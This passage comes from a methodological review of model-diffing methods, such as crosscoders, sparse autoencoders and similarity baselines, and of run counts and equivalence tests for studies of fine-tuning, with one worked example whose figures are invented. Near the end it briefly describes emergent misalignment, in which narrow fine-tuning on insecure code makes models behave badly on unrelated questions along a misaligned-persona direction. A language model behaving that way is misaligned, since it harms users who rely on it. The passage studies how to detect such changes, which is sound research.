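They compute the same multiplier for the chat model and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that only the chat model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both have it equally.

Two further ratios distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. After complete shrinkage, the feature is missing from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model, so it should appear in the reconstruction error. It should appear in the reconstruction itself after latent decoupling, because other features have rebuilt it. Minder and colleagues therefore fit the feature separately to the error and to the reconstruction. They also compute both ratios for features that the two models clearly share, as a null baseline.

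Researchers trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 active features per token in each. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model. Most failed the test for exclusivity, which required a reconstruction ratio below 0.5 and an error ratio below 0.2. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared features, and their error ratios reached about 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer apparently exclusive features, but most of these passed, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared features.

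Minder and colleagues tested how well crosscoder features explain the difference between a base model's behaviour and a chat model's. They took 3,176 features from each of two crosscoders, one trained with L1 and one with BatchTopK, and ranked them by relative decoder norm. They then added each half of the ranking to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own next-token predictions this closed. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead brought their results nearly level with BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful features, but ranking by decoder norm didn't identify them.

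Some problems remain with BatchTopK. Over whole replies, adding all the features closed only 59% of the gap, and swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. So having few exclusive features doesn't mean that training changed little, because much of the change may lie outside the dictionary. The chat model's activations also generally have larger norms, which moves even shared features above 0.5, so the centre of the shared group is a better reference point than 0.5.

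The relative decoder norm also ignores direction. A feature whose two directions are equally long but at right angles still scores 0.5, so one should also check the cosine between them. And because both models share one activation strength, a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now activates in new situations. Suppose a base model has a feature for refusals in novels, and chat training makes it active on harmful requests too. Only the chat model activates it on those requests, so it may look new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that false positives may persist with BatchTopK and recommends treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

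### A null test with two identical models

The simplest null baseline for a crosscoder is to train it on two copies of the same model. Kassem and colleagues did this with their Delta-Crosscoder, which they designed to find the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. It uses BatchTopK and adds a loss for the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert (a^{\mathrm{ft}}-a^{\mathrm{base}})-(W^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\mathrm{dec}}-W^{\mathrm{base}}_{\mathrm{dec}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2.$$

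Here $z_\Delta$ contains the activation strengths of the non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The shared features, which make up the other 20%, can help rebuild the activations but not explain the difference.

Comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct tests whether a method designed to find differences also reports ones that don't exist. The relative norms of all non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the two decoder directions of a feature differed in length by about 3% at most. None of the features stood out when Kassem and colleagues used them to steer the model or looked at the texts that activated them most.

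Comparing a model with an identical copy shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models, but the test is an easy one. Both copies produce the same activations for the same text, so there is no difference to explain. The ordinary reconstruction loss also pushes the two decoders to match, since both must reconstruct the same activations from the same code. An L1 crosscoder could still fail by splitting a shared feature in two (latent decoupling), because the split doesn't increase its loss. The test is therefore a good check for latent decoupling and for programming errors.

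A baseline built from two identical copies of a model can't show what happens after harmless fine-tuning, because the copies have no drift. Any real training stage changes the activations at least slightly, which gives the extra loss something to fit. Nobody knows whether the highest norm would then rise from 0.506 to 0.55 or to 0.95, so 0.506 is not a usable threshold for a real stage. Training a crosscoder on a base model and its matched continued-pretraining arm would provide a usable threshold.

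Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0% across ten fine-tuned models, but they count a false positive when a method finds *no* feature that causes the fine-tuned behaviour, which is normally called a miss. For each model they tested the three features with the most extreme norms. In most cases only the top one had a systematic effect, so many of the others were false positives by the usual definition.

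### Features reserved for one model

Some crosscoders reserve part of the dictionary for each model in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, introduced dedicated feature crosscoders for comparing models with different architectures. In their main experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model and left 90% shared. A reserved feature has no decoder direction for the other model, so its relative norm is always 0 or 1. Researchers choose the number of reserved features, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

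Features reserved for one model would probably learn to represent something even if the two models didn't differ. A reserved feature is trained only on its own model's reconstruction error, and there is always some error left to reduce. In this experiment, the crosscoder left about 18% of the variance unexplained. A reserved feature can reduce that error by representing something the other model also represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used an extra loss that revives inactive features by training them on the remaining error.

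Their results fit this expectation. Reserved features made up 10% of the dictionary, but only 5.0% of the dictionary was dead at the end of training. Even if every dead feature was reserved, about half of the reserved features must have been in use. Some of these may be truly exclusive, since Llama and Qwen differ. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend using the method only to screen for candidates.

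Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the dedicated crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which about 51 were exclusive to each of two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Some of its reserved features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because they consider missing a dangerous feature worse than checking a harmless one. Repeating the simulation with no exclusive concepts would show how many reserved features the crosscoder still uses.

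An identical-model test would also be informative, but the norms can't move towards 0.5. A researcher would instead count the reserved features in use and look for pairs with the same direction, one reserved for each copy. In early experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", which, judging by the name, are such pairs. The Delta-Crosscoder avoids this problem because its non-shared features keep both decoder directions. Their norms could and did return to 0.5.

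To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a feature's direction, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Features with completely different effects got the top exclusivity score of 5. One such feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". It seems more likely that the translation failed than that Qwen has no representation of floating islands.

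Which features appear also depends on the seed, as it does with separate SAEs. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three training runs, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several narrower features about Chinese politics each appeared in two.

### One SAE for all checkpoints

An ordinary SAE can also serve as a shared dictionary. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, pooled activations from a base model and its later checkpoints, trained one SAE on all of them and applied it to each model. This method, which they call Fixed-SAE Track, is fairer than using an SAE trained only on the base model, which would probably describe the later models less well. But a feature that exists only in the last of 13 checkpoints can appear in at most a thirteenth of the training data, so the SAE may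 not learn it.

They define a feature's drift as the change in its average activation between the base model and the final checkpoint. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics and measured activations at the last token of each prompt. The largest drift of any feature rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a small, gradual change, concentrated in late layers and mostly in features for formatting.

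The drift can be called "small" only in comparison with other drift in the same study, where a few features drifted much more than the rest and late layers drifted more than early ones. The study has no continued-pretraining arm, random-reward arm or repeated run that differs only in seed. Continued pretraining might also change the late layers most, in which case the pattern would have little to do with reinforcement learning.

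The appendix does compare runs that used different algorithms and datasets. Across four algorithms, the rank correlation between the features' drifts averaged 0.42, well above the zero expected by chance. Without repeats of the same recipe, one can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the algorithm and how much from the seed. Even the agreement may not be specific to reinforcement learning. Adding worked examples to the prompt caused feature shifts that had a correlation of 0.46 with the drift from training, possibly because both push the model towards the same answer format.

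The scale of the drift is also unclear. The appendix lists individual features with drifts of +0.47, +0.81 and −0.55, although 0.060 is supposed to be the maximum at layer 27. A different normalisation or choice of tokens might explain this, but Du and colleagues don't say. Averages can also hide change, because a feature that becomes stronger on half the prompts and weaker on the other half can have no average drift.

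The change looks larger when measured by the Jaccard similarity between the features active in the base model and those active in the final model, which was 0.716. If this describes a typical prompt, about 5 of its 32 active features were different. Some of these may already have been close to the cut-off. Comparing two sibling runs would show how much of this turnover is ordinary. The SAE also leaves slightly more than half of the variance unexplained, so changes there are not detected.

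Du and colleagues tested whether the amplified features matter by adding their directions to the base model's activations at layer 27. They scored the answers with and without requiring the format that training had rewarded. The table shows the results at the most effective of four steering strengths.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
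|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of training, which in this short run was mostly a change in format. The differences in the middle column are well within the margin of error.

Du and colleagues steered with random directions as a control and report that these did not produce the same peak, but they give no figures. To match the treatment of the real features, the random directions should have the same total length, and one should try them at all four strengths and keep the best result. Even then, random directions are an easy control to beat. A harder one would use the features that drift most when the model only continues pretraining on correctly formatted solutions. If those worked equally well, the steering result would be little evidence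 of anything specific to reinforcement learning.

Another experiment has better-documented controls. Removing a set of features linked to arithmetic from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

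Even with a fixed dictionary, results can depend on which dictionary is chosen. Du and colleagues trained several types of SAE on the same activations and compared the features that reinforcement learning amplified most. Among the sparse types, the best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, which is above the 0.05 for random directions but far below the usual match threshold of 0.7. Formatting features grew stronger in every type of SAE, but the specific features differed between types.

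### Comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

A study of two training stages may use two crosscoders, which brings back the problem of retraining. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning from the final answers. They then trained a separate L1 crosscoder to compare each copy with the base model.

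Most features were shared in both comparisons, with relative norms near 0.5. But the supervised model had many features with norms above 0.8, some of them close to 1, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had very few at either extreme. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning creates many specialised features and discards old ones, whereas reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's features.

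Retraining a crosscoder could change the number of features in these tails, and the study reports no repeat runs to show by how much. This variation probably can't explain why the supervised model always had the heavier tail. The pattern appeared in three base models and in two further crosscoders, each trained jointly on a base model and both of its tuned versions. If only chance in crosscoder training decided these five comparisons, each would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that all five would favour supervised fine-tuning would be 1 in 32.

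The L1 penalty is a more serious problem because it can make a feature that is only weaker in one model appear absent from it, an effect called complete shrinkage. If supervised fine-tuning moderately changes the strength of many features, the crosscoder may produce a long tail of features that appear exclusive to one model. The joint crosscoders use the same kind of penalty, so they don't rule this out. Applying Latent Scaling to the features in both tails would show how many are really exclusive.

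The learning rate also differed between the two stages, at 0.00005 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning. With an optimiser such as Adam, the same number of steps could move the supervised model's weights about 50 times as far. Reinforcement learning may have taken more steps, which would narrow the gap, but the heavier tail may still reflect how far the weights moved rather than the kind of training. A supervised run at the lower learning rate would test this, as would continued-pretraining runs at each rate.

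The text used to train the crosscoders may also have contributed. Half of it was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which probably resemble the worked solutions the supervised model learned to imitate. Features for that style would be active often and easy to find. Anything specific to the reinforcement-learned model's way of writing would be rarer in this text.

Retraining matters more for another of the study's findings. Shi and colleagues trained a new crosscoder for each of five checkpoints per stage and compared the 50 features with the highest relative norms in each. These features largely stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning, but hardly overlapped between neighbouring checkpoints for most of reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features.

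But as they point out, feature 2026 in one crosscoder need not correspond to feature 2026 in another. One would therefore expect negligible overlap between two unrelated crosscoders, even if the model hadn't changed. The high overlap for supervised fine-tuning suggests that the crosscoders shared their starting weights, which would keep some features in the same positions. In the reinforcement-learned model, nearly all norms are close to 0.5, so small random differences could decide which features make the top 50. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order, would show how much overlap to expect without any change in the model.

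Shi and colleagues also looked for features that help the reinforcement-learned model on tasks outside mathematics. They selected questions that this model answered correctly and the base model got wrong, then set the chosen features to a high value in the base model. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, this corrected 36.3% of the answers in one base model and 12.5% in another. Since the original answers were all wrong, switching at random to one of the other three options would correct a third of them on average.

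The results include no control with randomly chosen features, so the intervention may have done little more than disturb the model's answers. PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, has only two options per question, so changing a wrong answer always makes it correct. The gains of 28.2 and 32.9 points on PIQA may therefore reflect only how often the intervention changed the answer.

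## Combining the baselines in one study

Each baseline rules out one explanation for a change inside a network, so most studies of a training stage need more than one. The baselines fit into a single design with one base model and three sets of training runs.

### A complete design

A study of instruction tuning could start fifteen runs from the same base model, each with its own seed. Five are sibling runs of the real stage, five continue pretraining on text the model hasn't seen, and five repeat the instruction tuning with the answers shuffled among the questions. All fifteen use the same number of steps, batch size and learning rates, and start with a fresh optimiser state. Researchers then train two SAEs on the base model and two on each of three runs from every group, for a total of 20.

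| Comparison | What it tests | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Real run with the base model, tokens shuffled | Whether the layers correspond at all | None |
| Real run with real run | Whether the change repeats | Four more real runs |
| Real run with continued run | Whether further pretraining would have done the same | Five runs |
| Real run with shuffled run | Whether the change depends on which answer goes with which question | Five runs |
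| Two SAEs on one model | How many features would fail to match anyway | 20 SAEs |

If compute is short, the SAEs should be dropped first, unless the claim is about features. The shuffled-answer runs can be dropped next, since they matter only for claims about the content of the training signal and don't give a floor for the size of a change. The continued-pretraining runs should stay, because only they separate the effects of this stage from those of training in general. In a study of whether the rewards matter in reinforcement learning, the order reverses, and the random-reward runs should stay. Dropping a whole arm is usually better than cutting every arm to three runs, since three runs per arm can barely reach significance.

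Pooling the estimate of run-to-run noise across arms also saves runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations, one five times and the other 15 twice each. These 35 runs gave a noise estimate with 19 degrees of freedom, compared with at most 4 from any single configuration. When it had only one run per configuration, the study had to infer the noise from the spread of the effects, and that estimate was more than five times as large. But pooling assumes that all arms are equally noisy, which is probably false for shuffled-answer runs, since accuracy varied widely between seeds in models trained on wrong labels.

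To compare two arms, one needs the similarities within each arm as well as those between them. Let $\bar s_{RR}$ be the average similarity between two real runs, $\bar s_{CC}$ between two continued runs, and $\bar s_{RC}$ between a real and a continued run. Then

$$E=\bar s_{RR}+\bar s_{CC}-2\,\bar s_{RC}$$

estimates the squared distance between the changes that the two arms make on average. It rests on the same assumptions as the shared fraction for sibling runs. The similarities within the arms show how much the runs vary by chance, and $E$ subtracts that variation. If the two kinds of training produced the same range of models, $E$ would average zero.

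### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe one layer, compared with the variant of CKA that leaves out the diagonal.

| Pair of models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Base and real | 0.90 |
| Base and continued | 0.95 |
| Base and shuffled | 0.86 |
| Two real runs | 0.96 |
| Two continued runs | 0.97 |
| Two shuffled runs | 0.92 |
| Real and continued | 0.89 |
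| Real and shuffled | 0.90 |
| Base and a model pretrained with another seed | 0.75 |
| Base and real, with the tokens shuffled | 0.02 |

Most of the change repeats across real runs. Two runs have a similarity of 0.96 to each other and 0.90 each to the base, so the shared fraction of the change is $1-0.04/0.20=0.80$. For continued pretraining, the shared fraction is 0.70.

The real runs also moved further from the base than the continued runs did, with squared distances, $2(1-s)$, of 0.20 and 0.10 respectively. If every real run is less similar to the base than every continued run, an exact permutation test gives a p-value of 1/252.

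Next comes direction. The repeatable part of the real change has a squared length of $0.80\times0.20=0.16$, and that of the continued change $0.70\times0.10=0.07$. $E$ is $0.96+0.97-1.78=0.15$. The cosine between the two repeatable changes is therefore

$$\frac{0.16+0.07-0.15}{2\sqrt{0.16\times0.07}}\approx0.38.$$

Squaring this gives 0.14, so about 14% of the repeatable change lies in the same direction as the layer's change under further pretraining. The same calculation for the shuffled runs gives an $E$ of 0.08, a cosine of 0.78 and a share of 61%.

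Suppose two SAEs match on 40% of features when both are trained on the base model, 42% when both are trained on the model from one real run, and 36% when one is trained on each. Dividing 36% by the within-model rate of about 41% corrects for the effect of retraining the SAE and gives a match rate of 0.88. If the corrected rate for continued pretraining is 0.96, the real stage changed the features a little more than ordinary drift did, but much less than the raw 36% suggests.

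We would conclude that instruction tuning changed this layer repeatably, by more than the same amount of pretraining would have, and mostly in a different direction. About three fifths of the repeatable change also occurred with shuffled answers, so the format, the objective or the wording of the answers could account for it. The other two fifths depended on which answer was paired with which question.

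In this table, instruction tuning's 0.90 indicates a large change to the layer when compared with the 0.95 for continued pretraining, but a small change when compared with the 0.75 between pretraining seeds. Both conclusions are right because the baselines measure different things. Continued pretraining shows how far a network drifts when training simply goes on, while pretraining seeds show how far apart two networks can be and still do much the same job. Naming the baseline resolves the apparent disagreement, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report their choice of null.

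### Counting runs

A similarity score may be computed from 100,000 tokens, but the sample size for a claim about a training stage is the number of runs. Tokens from one run all pass through the same weights, so any quirk of that run affects all of them. Counting them as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number before computing any statistics.

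Treating dependent measurements as independent can make a tiny difference look statistically significant. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with different objectives. Treating its 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushed the p-values far below 0.05, so the study reports effect sizes instead. Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated a related problem in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. When results varied widely between seeds, 95% intervals that resampled only the test items contained the true value about 53% of the time, however many runs were averaged. Resampling the runs as well raised this to 84% with two runs per method, and to 94 or 95% with five to eight.

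An exact permutation test, which tries every possible relabelling of the runs, is a good choice with so few data points. Six runs can form two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, so with three runs per arm a one-sided p-value can't go below 1/20, even if the arms don't overlap. With five runs per arm there are 252 ways, so the minimum is 1/252, or about 0.004.

These limits apply to a directional question, such as whether the real runs are further from the base. $E$ stays the same when the arms' labels are swapped, so its smallest p-values are twice as large, 1/10 and 1/126. Giving matching runs in the two arms the same seed and data order can reduce noise, but then labels may be swapped only within pairs, which gives 32 arrangements for five pairs. The arms can differ in size, so a released model that exists only once can be compared with 19 control runs, and the smallest possible p-value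 is then 1/20.

The number of runs a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and saw almost no gain in accuracy. They built five more training corpora to fix this before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. Its three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any difference they had been trying to explain. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But three runs were enough to show the change in reasoning language, because all three reasoned in Greek and the base model had not done so in any of 1,000 answers.

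### Dictionaries within runs, and many layers at once

SAEs add a second source of chance inside each run. If an arm has $n$ runs with $k$ dictionaries each, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{dict}}^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{dict}}$ the one between dictionaries on the same run. More dictionaries reduce only the second term.

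Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 between training runs and 0.03 between dictionaries trained on the same run, and there is enough compute to train ten dictionaries. Training all ten on one run gives a standard error of 0.022. Training two on each of five runs reduces it to 0.013, and training one on each of ten runs reduces it to 0.011. Anyone who treated ten dictionaries from a single run as ten independent results would report a standard error of 0.009, less than half the correct value of 0.022.

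Training runs usually cost more than dictionaries, so one per run isn't always best. The most efficient number is

$$k=\frac{\sigma_{\text{dict}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a run}}{\text{cost of a dictionary}}},$$

which comes to three here if a run costs four times as much as a dictionary. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) plans a reinforcement-learning study in a similar way, by estimating separately how much its scores vary with the training seed, the test map and chance in the evaluation. For SAEs the noise can be very large. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of one type of SAE on 34 scores. For 15 of these scores, differences between the variants made up less than a tenth of the variance, and the rest came from the seed and from the point in training at which the score was taken.

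When every layer is tested, a Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of layers. With 32 layers, the smallest possible value rises from 1/252 to 0.13, so even a layer that separated the arms perfectly would not be significant. It is better to divide each layer's difference by its typical size under relabelling, then compare the largest result across layers with the largest from each relabelling. This is the same comparison of maxima as in a search over pairs of layers, but it relabels runs instead of shuffling tokens. The smallest possible p-value remains 1/252.

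The numbers are worse for features. If researchers apply one fixed dictionary of 16,384 features to every run, about 65 features will perfectly separate five real runs from five control runs by chance. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false discoveries, no feature would count as significant at the 5% level unless about 1,300 features separated the runs perfectly. It is more practical to use some of the runs to choose a short list of features and then test only those features on the other runs.

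### When a change does not exceed its baseline

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) give a good example using performance scores in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned six pretrained models of electrical brain recordings on five datasets and compared each with a copy of the network that started from random weights. Pretraining improved the average score over five seeds in 23 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, but only 5 of these gains, and one drop, were more than twice their standard deviation across seeds.

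A single seed could easily have been misleading. For one model, pretraining appeared to reduce performance by 0.060 on one seed, but the average over five seeds was a gain of 0.059. On two of the datasets, each seed also drew a new split of the subjects, so the spread across seeds there reflects differences in the split as well as in training.

Requiring a gain to exceed twice the standard deviation is a strict test. With five seeds and the formula Jeon and colleagues use for the standard deviation, the standard error of the average is half the standard deviation, so a gain had to exceed four standard errors. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for 7 gains and 2 losses, and 5 results remained significant after correction for testing 30 combinations.

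Many of the 18 gains that missed the bar are probably real, but five seeds are too few to show which ones. If pretraining had no effect anywhere, gains and losses would be equally likely, and 23 or more gains out of 30 would occur about 3 times in 1,000. The true probability is higher because the combinations share models and datasets.

If a layer doesn't differ significantly from the continued-pretraining baseline, the stage may have left it unchanged, or the runs may be too noisy to tell. Showing that a difference is small requires an equivalence test. Before the experiment, researchers fix a margin $\delta$ below which a difference wouldn't matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the difference is $-\delta$ or lower and one against the hypothesis that it is $\delta$ or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the difference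 is inside the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that running two tests needs no further correction because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true.

In another layer of the invented example, average similarity to the base might be 0.974 for the continued runs and 0.972 for the real runs, with an equivalence margin of 0.01. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.004, five runs per arm give a 90% interval for the difference of −0.003 to 0.007. This lies within the margin, so the arms count as equivalent. With a standard deviation of 0.008, the interval is −0.007 to 0.011, which extends past the margin, so the study would show neither a difference nor equivalence. $E$ also needs a margin, because two models can be equally far from the base in different directions.

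Equivalence is expensive to establish. If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of passing takes roughly

$$n\approx\frac{17\,\tau^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the margin quadruples the cost. Knopov and Shvai derived this formula after a disappointing experiment of Knopov's. Two methods of training an image model had differed by less than 0.006 on a detection score, but with two runs each they had failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. Given the noise in those runs, even identical methods would have passed only about 3% of the time, and an 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method.

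The estimate of 12 runs is very uncertain because the noise was estimated from only a few runs. Its approximate 95% interval is 4 to 3,542 runs. Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance from a pilot study, and never with fewer than five runs.

### Small changes with large effects

A change can be small by all of these baselines and still matter a great deal, as narrow fine-tuning shows most clearly. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that the LoRA update from such training lay along an existing direction for a misaligned persona 3.7 times as much as expected by chance. Full fine-tuning spread its changes more widely. If chance means an even spread over, say, 4,096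 directions, the persona direction still accounts for less than 0.1% of the LoRA update's squared change, so a score for the whole layer would barely reflect it.

CKA could miss such a change completely. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Yang and Park, found that much of what models infer from scattered fine-tuning examples amounts to adding one vector that points towards a concept they already represent. If fine-tuning adds the same vector at every token, CKA stays at exactly 1 however many runs are added, because centring removes the vector. The Delta-Crosscoder is designed to find such narrow changes, but it doesn't show which of them matter.

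Researchers usually argue that margins should depend on the model's behaviour. They could vary the share of critical data, as Kaplan did with harmful medical advice, and record the internal score and the behaviour for each mixture. The margin would be the internal change that accompanies the smallest shift in behaviour they care about. Ding and colleagues judge similarity scores on a related principle, by how well the scores track differences in function.

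Few margins are chosen this way. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tests whether two kinds of probe are equivalent with a margin of 0.03, twice a tolerance it had measured for differences between its best layers. That margin is based on the precision of the score, and a difference of 0.03 could still matter. Knopov's margin of 0.01 is better justified, because a smaller gain would not have been worth the trouble of using the more complicated method.

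A functional margin works only if behaviour and the internal score change together. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using small transformers and an artificial language in which every symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on text that omitted half of the expansions. The share of omitted expansions in the models' output soon fell from one half to almost zero.

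To test whether the models still represented the meaning of the deleted expansions, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the activations. The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the deleted expansions had disappeared from the output, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

The reply therefore fails for the behaviour of producing deleted expansions. This behaviour had changed almost completely before the similarity score moved, so no usable margin on the score would have detected the change. When Luo and colleagues used a linear approximation that kept the pretrained features fixed, it suppressed the lowest-level rules at the normal speed but the higher-level ones more slowly. Changes in the features therefore contributed to the early shift in behaviour, and the similarity score did not detect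 them.

The reply is more convincing for another behaviour, predicting the text that follows a passage containing deleted expansions. This ability depends on understanding those expansions, and it began to decline at about the same time as the similarity. A margin on an internal score can work if the behaviour relies on the representation being measured.

The slow change also shows what behavioural tests can miss. While the representations were intact, retraining on the full language brought back most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network learned them. After the representations had deteriorated, most of this advantage was gone, although the models hardly produced deleted expansions in either case. (Luo and colleagues ran this retraining test with only one seed.)

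They attribute the slow drift to accumulated noise in the updates. Steady pressure from the data moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps, while noise moves them in proportion to the learning rate times the square root of that number. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make the change in behaviour take ten times as many steps and the drift a hundred times as many. Runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern. Two training stages with different learning rates can therefore have the same effect on behaviour but differ in drift, which is another reason to match learning rates between arms.

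The evidence from natural language is weaker. Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French nearly vanished from the model's output well before step 100, and its representations of French sentences deteriorated after that. The two changes came in the same order, but much closer together. Each pretrained model had only one fine-tuning run per language. In two Qwen2.5-Coder models, this separation appeared only in limited cases.

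Even so, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a small internal change doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. To rule out a behavioural change, researchers have to measure behaviour directly in every arm and set a separate margin for it.
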